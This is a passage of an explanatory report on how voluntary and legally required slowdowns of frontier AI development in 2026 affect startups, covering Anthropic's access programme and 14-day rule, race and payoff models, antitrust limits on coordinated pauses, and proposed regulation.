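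| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 | None |

Small firms and individuals can qualify. A bug hunter working alone can apply for Defense Access with a paid Claude subscription and a passport. For Red Team Access, a security-testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one can still apply if it registered its business at least a year ago, employs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and can show recent work for a client. A six-month-old startup with no such credential may therefore have to wait. A startup also needs background checks and company-controlled devices, which are a bigger burden for a small firm than a large one.

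Münch's *Mondoo Accepted into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* describes the admission of Mondoo, a smaller security company, to an earlier version of the programme that did not yet include Mythos. No public figures show how many small companies have applied or how many Anthropic has turned down. Members of Project Glasswing, the scheme through which Apple and Nvidia got the Mythos preview, did not have to apply again for current models.

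The larger obstacle for startups is the restriction on what they may sell. Approval covers only security work on a company's own systems. With a further approval, the company's staff can use Mythos to serve clients, if the clients receive only finished work. The company can also apply to sell a defensive product built on Mythos if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. But Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model, the kind many AI startups sell.

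Anthropic's own apps already let approved customers prompt Mythos. A startup's coding tool can offer the same access only if the tool supports the programme and Anthropic has approved the user. Anthropic has a sound safety reason for this rule, because a startup that resold open access to Mythos could pass the model's hacking abilities to people Anthropic had never checked. The rule still gives Anthropic's apps an advantage in this market. Anthropic has been loosening the restriction, as in early October it was not yet accepting applications for any product built on Mythos.

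### The 14-day rule

Anthropic's newest restriction bars its own researchers from using a model that advances the frontier in research aimed at making future models more capable until 14 days after the model finishes training. Amodei called this an experiment and wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

The rule does not delay sales, because Anthropic can spend the two weeks testing the model and preparing its release, as it would have done anyway. The wording also allows staff to use the model to write code for Claude Code or a legal plugin, so the rule does not reduce the advantage that most worries competing startups.

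Waiting two weeks to use a new model slows research by much less than 14 days, because researchers can carry on with older models. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they would fall behind by 2.8 days of work at the old pace, which they could make up in about 2.3 days once they had the new model. If it would double their speed, they would lose seven days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticised the rule as far too weak. He calculated that even if research stopped completely during each wait, the total delay over six generations of models would be only 84 days. With the 20% speed-up, the total would be about 14 days.

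The rule could still matter slightly to startups in the long run. A developer that keeps its best model in-house can use it to build a better one, so holding back a release may also widen the gap in the next generation. The 14-day rule delays that use only briefly. Anthropic held its first Mythos-class model for about four months, and under this rule it could have used the model in capability research for all but the first two weeks.

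## Whether one developer can slow down while its rivals do not

Anthropic can wait 14 days before using a new model in its research without losing customers. Keeping better models off the market for a year would be much harder, because its customers could buy from a developer that hadn't slowed down. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the Pacing the Frontier letter by the end of July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" made it impractical for any company to slow down alone. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic had each slowed part of their work within four months.

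### How customers pass on the pressure

When a startup moves to a faster rival, its monthly payments go to that rival. The developer that slowed down then has less money for chips and staff, and the rival has more. If enough customers leave, the developer may have to end the slowdown before its safeguards are ready.

Most startups won't leave over a short lag, because switching also costs money. The startup in the earlier example would switch only if it expected its provider to lag for more than five months. This break-even point varies between startups, so more of them will leave the longer they expect a slowdown to last.

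Suppose a developer earns $100 million a month from startups. Startups that provide 10% of this revenue would leave if they expected a lag of more than one month. Those that provide another 20% would leave if they expected more than three months, and those that provide another 40% if they expected more than six. The rest would not leave. Any startup that leaves stays away for a year.

| Expected lag | Monthly revenue that leaves | Loss over the year | Loss per month of lag |
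|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Six weeks | $10 million | $120 million | $80 million |
| Four months | $30 million | $360 million | $90 million |
| Eight months | $70 million | $840 million | $105 million |

The eight-month lag costs seven times as much as the six-week lag, though it is less than six times as long. The two-week lag costs nothing, because no startup would find it worth switching.

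Customers respond to how far behind they expect a developer to fall, so an open-ended pause can lose a developer more customers than one with an end date, even if both last equally long. Customers also compare the models already on sale. Rojas points out that Anthropic's delay leaves its current models available, so its customers have little reason to switch until a rival releases something better.

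Startups that already use two providers can react faster. They can send more of their requests to whichever model does better on their tests, without paying to switch. But the rival needs enough computing power to serve them. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its capacity. That plan is for individual users, not API customers, but a rival with full data centres would struggle to take many startups from a developer that slowed down.

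### Two developers deciding whether to slow down

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table below gives made-up payoffs for two developers, A and B, with A's payoff first. Each payoff is a single number that covers everything a developer cares about, including profit, keeping its staff and avoiding a disaster.

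| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows down, A gets a payoff of 10 by racing and 8 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 2 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 5 each, although each would have got 8 if both had slowed down.

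A developer in this position can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep racing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

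Now suppose few customers leave a developer that slows down alone. That developer keeps more of its revenue, so its payoff rises from 2 to 6. Its rival, which keeps racing, gains fewer customers, so the rival's payoff falls from 10 to 9.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 8, 8 | 6, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, 6 | 5, 5 |

If B races, A now does better by slowing (6 rather than 5), but if B slows, A still does better by racing (9 rather than 8). So one developer slows while the other races, and neither could gain by switching alone.

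The payoffs don't determine which developer slows. Each would rather be the one that races and gets 9, so both may keep racing in the hope that the other slows. If neither knows what the other will do and each slows with probability one half, neither can raise its own average payoff by changing its probability. Both would then race a quarter of the time, and each would average 7, less than the 8 each would get if both slowed.

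The events of August somewhat resembled this situation. Anthropic argued in a report that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and days later OpenAI paused some of its work. Axios observed that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules. But Anthropic may have thought its models were less dangerous than OpenAI's. If so, the two companies had different payoffs, and neither was taking advantage of the other.

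Two developers can sustain a slowdown more easily if they face the same choice with every new model. Suppose each developer in the first table slows down as long as the other does, but races in every later round once the other has raced. Racing now gains a developer 2 points in this round and loses it 3 points in every later one. Slowing down is the better choice if a developer values each round at least 40% as much as the one before it. This works only if each developer can see what the other is doing and there will be a next round. A developer has much less reason to hold back if it expects that whichever company first builds some very powerful AI will win outright.

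### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of this kind, in which *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

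A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a working AI, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

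In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so its expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

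Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

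More teams make a disaster more likely in all three cases here, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. Extra teams then make the race safer, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win. The general result creates a tradeoff for startups, which get lower prices when more developers compete. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With five teams that know nothing about any team's capability, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

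More surprisingly, teams' knowledge of each other's capability can make a disaster more likely. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader can be only as safe as its lead over the second team allows. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, so its AI causes a disaster 70% of the time. This matters for OpenAI's November proposal to base limits partly on how well a model predicts text. If developers published such figures, rivals could check that everyone is slowing down, but a leader could also see that its rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues recognised this dilemma, noting that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

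The race model leaves out customers. It has a single winner, and teams earn nothing before the finish, whereas AI developers sell each generation of models. Customers can add to the pressure to keep up, since a developer may lose income over a small lag long before anyone builds a transformative AI. But switching costs can also ease that pressure, because a developer that falls six weeks behind keeps most of its customers and can catch up with its next model. Some customers will also pay more for a safer product, while in the race model safety only slows a team down.

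### The race to the top

Amodei argues in his second essay that competition can also spread good behaviour. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible, and market-like forces push its rivals to adopt them. He acknowledges that the commercial race to the bottom is very real, but thinks the race to the top can counteract it.

He says that in a world where a sizable number of organisations can build powerful AI, what matters is how they build it, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland, whose forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, studies how AI development might speed up, disagrees. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. If that is right, a careful company that keeps pace with its rivals will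 still build something dangerous.

Amodei next argues that rivals copy what the careful company does. They can use the safety techniques it publishes, and they have to compete with it for staff. When recruits accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few do, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

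The main evidence for this is Amodei's own experience of recruiting, but a public example came in September. Within days of his proposal to embed outside evaluators, OpenAI agreed to it as well, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation. Evaluators cost a developer little and don't delay its models, though, while a slowdown is far more expensive to copy. Anthropic did not postpone its own training until more than three months after OpenAI announced its first training pause, so if OpenAI's example had any influence, it was slow.

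Slowing down can nevertheless help a developer keep its staff. Several senior people in safety and ethics had left OpenAI by August, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. In the payoff tables, keeping those researchers would raise the payoff from slowing alone.

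The hardest question in the argument is whether the careful company needs to be in the lead. Amodei thinks a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Some of Anthropic's former allies think the acceleration is the larger effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that some of them argued it had pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

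Amodei replies that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, despite many mistakes. But he has to show that AI is less risky than it would have been without Anthropic, and nobody can observe what would have happened. He also says in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. This weakens the case for leading, because a company could slow down a little and lose only some of its influence over rivals.

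### Doubts about the motives and the size of the slowdown

Some critics, including Albergotti, think the developers have slowed down because it suits their businesses. The EconoTimes article said a slowdown could give the leading companies the time they need to earn back the enormous sums they have spent on their existing models. It also said voluntary restraint might put off stricter laws, and expensive safety standards could keep smaller competitors from catching up.

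It also suggested that a safety pause could be a convenient excuse if models had stopped improving, but models continued to set records through the autumn. It is more plausible that developers want time to earn money from existing models, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic is moving some of the people who run its models for customers into safety and security work. A company that mainly wanted to earn more from those models would probably keep these people where they were.

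A developer's motive for slowing down may matter to startups mostly because it suggests how long the slowdown will last. A developer that slows to save money will probably speed up as soon as a rival starts taking its customers, while one that slows for safety will probably wait until its safeguards are ready, if it can afford to. In practice, the two kinds of slowdown can look much the same. Freedman expected both market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment to determine how long the companies' efforts would last.

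Other critics accept the motives but think the steps are far too small. Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Waiting periods had more effect in the same projections. Lifland estimated that if developers waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research, throughout the period of fastest progress, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay automation of the research by about two months and of the office work by about three and a half to five months. These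 are middle estimates from very wide ranges.

Häggström objects to Amodei's conditions as well as his numbers. Anthropic has not offered to adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and others will do the same. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The writer Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have replied in its defence.

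In the first payoff table, Häggström would have A slow down and accept a payoff of 2. He might also say that the table is wrong, because a developer that took the risk of extinction seriously would not assign racing a payoff of 5 or 10. The people who run these companies evidently weigh the risk differently, or doubt that stopping while their rivals continued would reduce it much.

If Lifland's estimates are roughly right, Anthropic's delay is weak evidence about whether a developer can sustain a serious slowdown alone. Parekh reports Amodei's view that six weeks is a lot when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true of the race to release the next model, but if the delay barely changes when the dangerous models arrive, Anthropic could get through it without showing that any developer could sustain a slowdown long enough to satisfy Anthropic's critics.

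### What slowing down cost in 2026

OpenAI has said more than once that its pauses were expensive. In August, it wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That expense comes from working more safely and continues after a pause ends.

OpenAI also said in November that its September pause in training and testing its most capable models had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. In September, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman expected the shift of focus to safety to have drawbacks but be worth it.

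OpenAI gave no figure for lost customers or revenue, and it had a reason to emphasise the harm from the pause. 凤凰网 reports that in the same November essay, Altman and Brockman called for shared safety standards, partly so that more cautious companies wouldn't fall behind. Their case is stronger if caution has already hurt OpenAI. Still, the pause must have set the company back somewhat, because it stopped researchers from using its best models with tools for several weeks.

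OpenAI's models did not visibly fall behind. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after disclosing its first training pause, and the model then held the record on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index until Claude Fable 5.2 beat it in November. Later that month, Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. OpenAI might have been well ahead by then without the pauses, but the rankings do show that it could pause twice and stay at or near the top. There is no comparable evidence for Anthropic, whose postponed model would not have been on sale yet anyway.

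Investors seemed untroubled by Anthropic's delay. Nolan reported that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Parekh, citing Reuters, put the rise at about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. Parekh's figures imply that the shares had closed at about $91.50 before the announcement, already up more than 10% from below $83 the week before.

Investors may have thought a six-week delay would cost little, or that better security would protect the company from a far more expensive accident. But Amodei announced the delay together with new security measures and proposals for legislation that would also bind Anthropic's rivals. The weekend before, rumours had also spread that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The rumours could have moved the price in either direction, though Nolan noted that the company hadn't confirmed them and that some experts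 thought them overblown.

Data on business customers don't show them abandoning OpenAI after it slowed down, and if anything, it gained ground. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported on 24 August that Ramp's payment data indicated a shift between OpenAI and Anthropic among American companies. OpenAI had disclosed its training pause only six days earlier, so the figures came far too soon to capture customers' reactions. Menlo Ventures' September survey also found that OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on model APIs had grown over the year, though Anthropic's had grown by more.

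CodeRabbit and Replit both moved most of their spending to OpenAI in the year of its pauses, but the large discount OpenAI offered Replit could easily have outweighed any worry about delayed models. Kharazian found that total AI spending by American businesses that use Ramp rose 1.65% in October, to a new peak. That figure covers every provider, so one developer could have lost customers to another without changing the total.

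The effect of slowing down is hard to isolate because so much else changed at the same time. Within about two months, OpenAI paused training, released a much better model and cut its prices. Anthropic raised costs for some heavy users and had to withdraw its best models in June. Both companies also kept selling new models, and customers can't react to the absence of a model they never expected. Even if OpenAI had lost customers that autumn, it would have been hard to tell whether the pauses were the reason.

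A better test would need one developer to release a model late for safety reasons while its rivals released theirs on time and nobody changed prices. Ramp could then compare businesses that already paid both the late developer and a rival, and so could shift their spending within days, with businesses that paid only the late developer. If slowing down drives customers away, the businesses with two providers should be the first to spend less on the late developer.

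## Agreed or legally required slowdowns and the position of smaller firms

A developer that slows down alone can lose customers to rivals that carry on. If every rival slows down by the same amount, those customers have no faster developer to switch to. Amodei made this argument in his September essay, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Some of the people who build the models want coordination for a more urgent reason. Axios reported in July that Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

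Competition lawyers see a problem with agreements among AI developers to slow down, since these agreements, like cartels, leave customers, including startups, without a better supplier.

### Three things developers might agree on

Calls for "coordination" can refer to quite different agreements.

A shared safety standard sets out what a developer must do before it trains or sells a model. For example, it might require every company to test whether its models can help someone make a biological weapon. A developer that passes early can release early, so the companies still compete on speed.

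A limit on how quickly models improve, perhaps through a cap on the computing power that goes into each new one, holds back even a developer that could safely go faster.

An agreement on release dates or output, such as a promise that nobody will sell a new frontier model before June, is the closest of these to an ordinary cartel, because buyers pay more when sellers restrict supply together.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, without considering any justification, and agreements to restrict output are a standard example. His analysis is about pauses, and the rest of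 this table is an inference from the general rules.

| Agreement | Likely treatment under Section 1 | Effect on startups |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety standards | Rule of reason, with more risk if the standard shuts out rivals | Late models only from developers that aren't ready |
| Limit on pace | Uncertain, with a serious risk of *per se* illegality | Slower improvement from every developer |
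| Release dates or output | Probably illegal *per se* | Late models from every developer, and probably higher prices |

Felstead applied the law to a detailed pause scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. Work resumes once the developers have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

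If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the companies have made no agreement and face little legal risk. A formal contract to stop is much riskier. Felstead also considers a version in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. He finds this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

The features that make a pause reliable also make it easier to challenge in court. A developer won't trust its rivals to stop unless there are firm commitments, inspections and consequences for cheating, and a plaintiff could use all of these to prove that an agreement exists.

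Safety might not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers had banned competitive bidding on the ground that price competition would endanger the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected that argument as an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in the transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and state lawsuits that federal agencies can't stop.

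Carmakers have faced antitrust cases over slowing technology down together. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American manufacturers of conspiring to hold back smog-control devices, and the case ended in a settlement. The European Union's treaty expressly bans agreements that limit "technical development", and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would have a better argument, because they would be holding back a source of danger rather than a protection against it, but they would still be competitors agreeing to develop something more slowly.

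### Existing protections

Developers already have some room to cooperate on safety. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. Partners who notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement also risk paying only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if they lose an antitrust lawsuit.

This could help developers that want to build safety tests together, which Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries antitrust law may deter. But the Act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict the partners' other research, so it could protect the tests in Alaga and Schuett's scheme without protecting the pause that follows a failed test.

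Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces competition law, gives similar advisory opinions. Neither document prevents a state or a customer from suing.

The FTC and the Justice Department currently have no general guidance on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and told businesses to consult the statutes and case law, according to the American Action Forum's *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026). They opened an inquiry into new guidance on 23 February 2026 and later extended the comment deadline to 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). The FTC asked about algorithmic pricing and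 data sharing, among other topics, and Felstead notes that several respondents raised safety cooperation between AI developers. He had proposed in Lawfare in March that the agencies confirm that good-faith safety research falls under the rule of reason. That would make shared standards legally safer, but it wouldn't settle whether developers may agree to pause.

### A lawsuit and a request for an exemption

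On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less, and want to represent paid subscribers nationwide. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

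The plaintiffs have to show an agreement. They point to the endorsements that Amodei's first essay received on the day he published it, and to the employees' letter in July. Their case looks difficult on the public record, because the endorsements set no dates or limits, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since slowed down at different times and for different stated reasons.

Public appeals to competitors can still carry some risk. The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. It did so in 2006 over remarks an executive at the advertising company Valassis made on a public earnings call. Asking the government for a rule is safer, because US law generally protects joint lobbying.

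Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. Both could be right, since developers need much less legal protection to share a safety test than to agree on limits to how fast they develop AI.

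The companies' request has apparently grown since then. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

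Some of his colleagues disagree. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on an earlier attempt to pass an antitrust exemption. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed another way to structure safety talks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of contributors whether existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion.

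A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold would avoid most of this. Companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring, as Felstead points out. He thought in June that no such law was imminent, and President Trump has since rejected calls for regulation. But Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Overriding a Trump veto would require two-thirds of each house.

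### Which proposals would delay new models

Amodei's second essay outlines legislation with five principles. The table compares them with other proposals and the European Union's existing powers. Most of the proposals still have little detail, so the effects on startups are inferences.

| Proposal or power | What it involves | Effect on what startups can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: risk assessments | Developers assess the dangers of their models | Little, if they do this during development |
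| Amodei: testing and auditing | Developers test their models and undergo audits | A delay if a release has to wait for the results |
| Amodei: embedded evaluators | Outsiders get employee-like access to each developer | None directly |
| Amodei: speed limit | Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones | None for the new model; later ones arrive somewhat later |
| Amodei: pacing the frontier | Limits on how fast the most capable models improve | Later or smaller improvements |
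| OpenAI: capability limits | A developer stops at a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough | None at first, then a delay with no fixed end |
| Mandatory government testing | The government can block a model that it considers dangerous | A direct delay, and possibly no release |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate a model and restrict, withdraw or recall it | Possible loss of a new or existing model in the EU |

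The speed limit would probably delay startups' access to the next model by less than the length of the wait. Suppose a new model makes a developer's researchers 20% faster. If they had to wait 60 days to use it, they would fall behind by 12 days of work at the old pace, which would take 10 days to make up with the new model. A 90-day wait would put them 15 days behind schedule. If the new model doubled their speed, the next one would arrive 30 to 45 days late. Developers could still sell the new model during the wait. The speed limit is a longer, compulsory version of the 14-day rule that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

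According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedding evaluators. Embedded evaluators wouldn't delay sales unless they had the power to stop a release.

Government review before a release would affect startups most directly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei wanted Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Like a release hold, a compulsory review would give the developer's own staff a head start unless the rule restricted internal use.

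David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said an approval agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", according to Fortune (2026). He also said it would handicap the United States against China, because China wouldn't adopt the same constraints. The length of the queue depends on how the agency is designed. If it has 30 days to decide, and a model can go on sale once that deadline passes, startups can plan for a month's delay. An agency with no deadline and few qualified testers could hold a model back for much longer.

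A review that lets only some customers use a model would be worse for most startups than one that delays access for everybody. A young startup would be unlikely to be approved, but its larger competitors might be. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted in Willison (2026), argues that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve frontier models to whatever hundred companies the government allows.

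The European Commission's powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it restricts a model, a startup that serves European customers could lose access even if competitors elsewhere keep theirs.

### Whether common rules would entrench the largest developers

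Critics say that safety rules would protect the leading developers from competition. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* objects that Amodei is asking for aggressive regulation of a race in which he has a large financial stake. Such a stake doesn't necessarily make a proposed rule bad, though, and even a sincere company can propose a rule that ruins its smaller rivals.

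The argument that smaller firms would suffer needs four premises:

1. Complying costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one.
2. The rules apply to small developers, or otherwise keep them from catching up.
3. With weaker competition, the leading developers charge more or treat their customers worse.
4. Smaller firms lose more from this than they gain from the slowdown.

Fixed costs are a problem for smaller firms because they take up a larger share of revenue. Suppose a law costs every developer it covers $10 million a year for tests, auditors and lawyers. That is about 0.015% of revenue for a developer earning $68 billion a year and 20% for one earning $50 million. Waiting can also be a fixed cost. A large developer can keep selling its older models while a new one is under review. A young company waiting to sell its first model has no revenue, so if it spends $4 million a month,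 a three-month review costs it $12 million.

Penalties can be just as lopsided. The EU's rule allows a maximum fine of €15 million for the company with $50 million in revenue, about a third of its revenue, compared with 3% for the large developer. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a small company might never pay that much, but its investors would have to consider the possibility.

These costs fall on companies that train models. Startups that build on someone else's model would pay only through the provider's prices. If the large developer passed on its whole compliance bill, a startup spending $1.2 million a year on that developer's models would pay about $180 more.

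The entrenchment argument is often made without distinguishing these two groups. *AI policy and regulation*, a summary by the news aggregator AI Insight Hub, lists startups' fears of a "50-state compliance nightmare" together with their fear of delayed access to frontier models. The compliance burden would matter to a startup that had to follow the states' rules itself, but delayed access could hurt a startup with no legal obligations of its own.

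Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, and that following it should not protect AI companies from liability for harm they carelessly cause. If those state laws covered only frontier developers, most startups would have nothing to file, but they could still lose access to a model in a state whose rules their provider hadn't met.

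A startup that builds on another company's model can switch to training its own. A coding startup might do this because its provider has raised prices or launched a competing app. A rule that made training too expensive would remove this option, and the provider would know the startup no longer had it. In the EU, modifying an existing model usually doesn't make a startup a model provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, it generally does so only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

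Large developers would have advantages even without new rules. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points to their control of computing infrastructure, training data, models and distribution channels. It predicted that the AI industry would become less competitive over time. If each new generation of models costs much more to train than the last, a fast race may drive out small developers more effectively than a slow one.

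### Where to draw the line

Amodei responds to the entrenchment argument that the rules would slow the leaders and leave smaller companies alone. In a post archived by The Code, he wrote that Anthropic prefers pacing that limits the best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". He added that the tests Anthropic has advocated at the White House and at CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, are more rigorous for frontier models than for others. In an earlier essay discussed by Lawfare, he urged lawmakers to spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

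Such a rule could help smaller developers. Suppose a challenger is 20 points behind the leader on a capability index and both improve by 14 points a year, so the gap stays the same. If a rule limits the leader to 7 points a year, the challenger catches up in just under three years. The same limit then applies to both, so the challenger can match the leader but can't easily overtake it. Investors hoping to fund the next leader might not find that very attractive.

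Lawmakers can define the frontier in several ways, including by a company's revenue and by the computing used to train a model. The heaviest duties in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI safety, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations has to publish a report about it and disclose critical safety incidents. Amodei therefore overstates the exemption when he says the law completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue.

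A revenue threshold also makes compliance costs jump at the cutoff. In the example above, a company that grew from $499 million to $501 million in revenue would take on a $10 million compliance bill for $2 million in extra revenue. It would have a reason to stay below the threshold for a while, or to sell itself to a larger company that already complies.

Thresholds based on computing power cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 6.9 million hours to reach that number. At $2 an hour, the run would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. The same calculation gives about $140 million for California's threshold, which is ten times higher.

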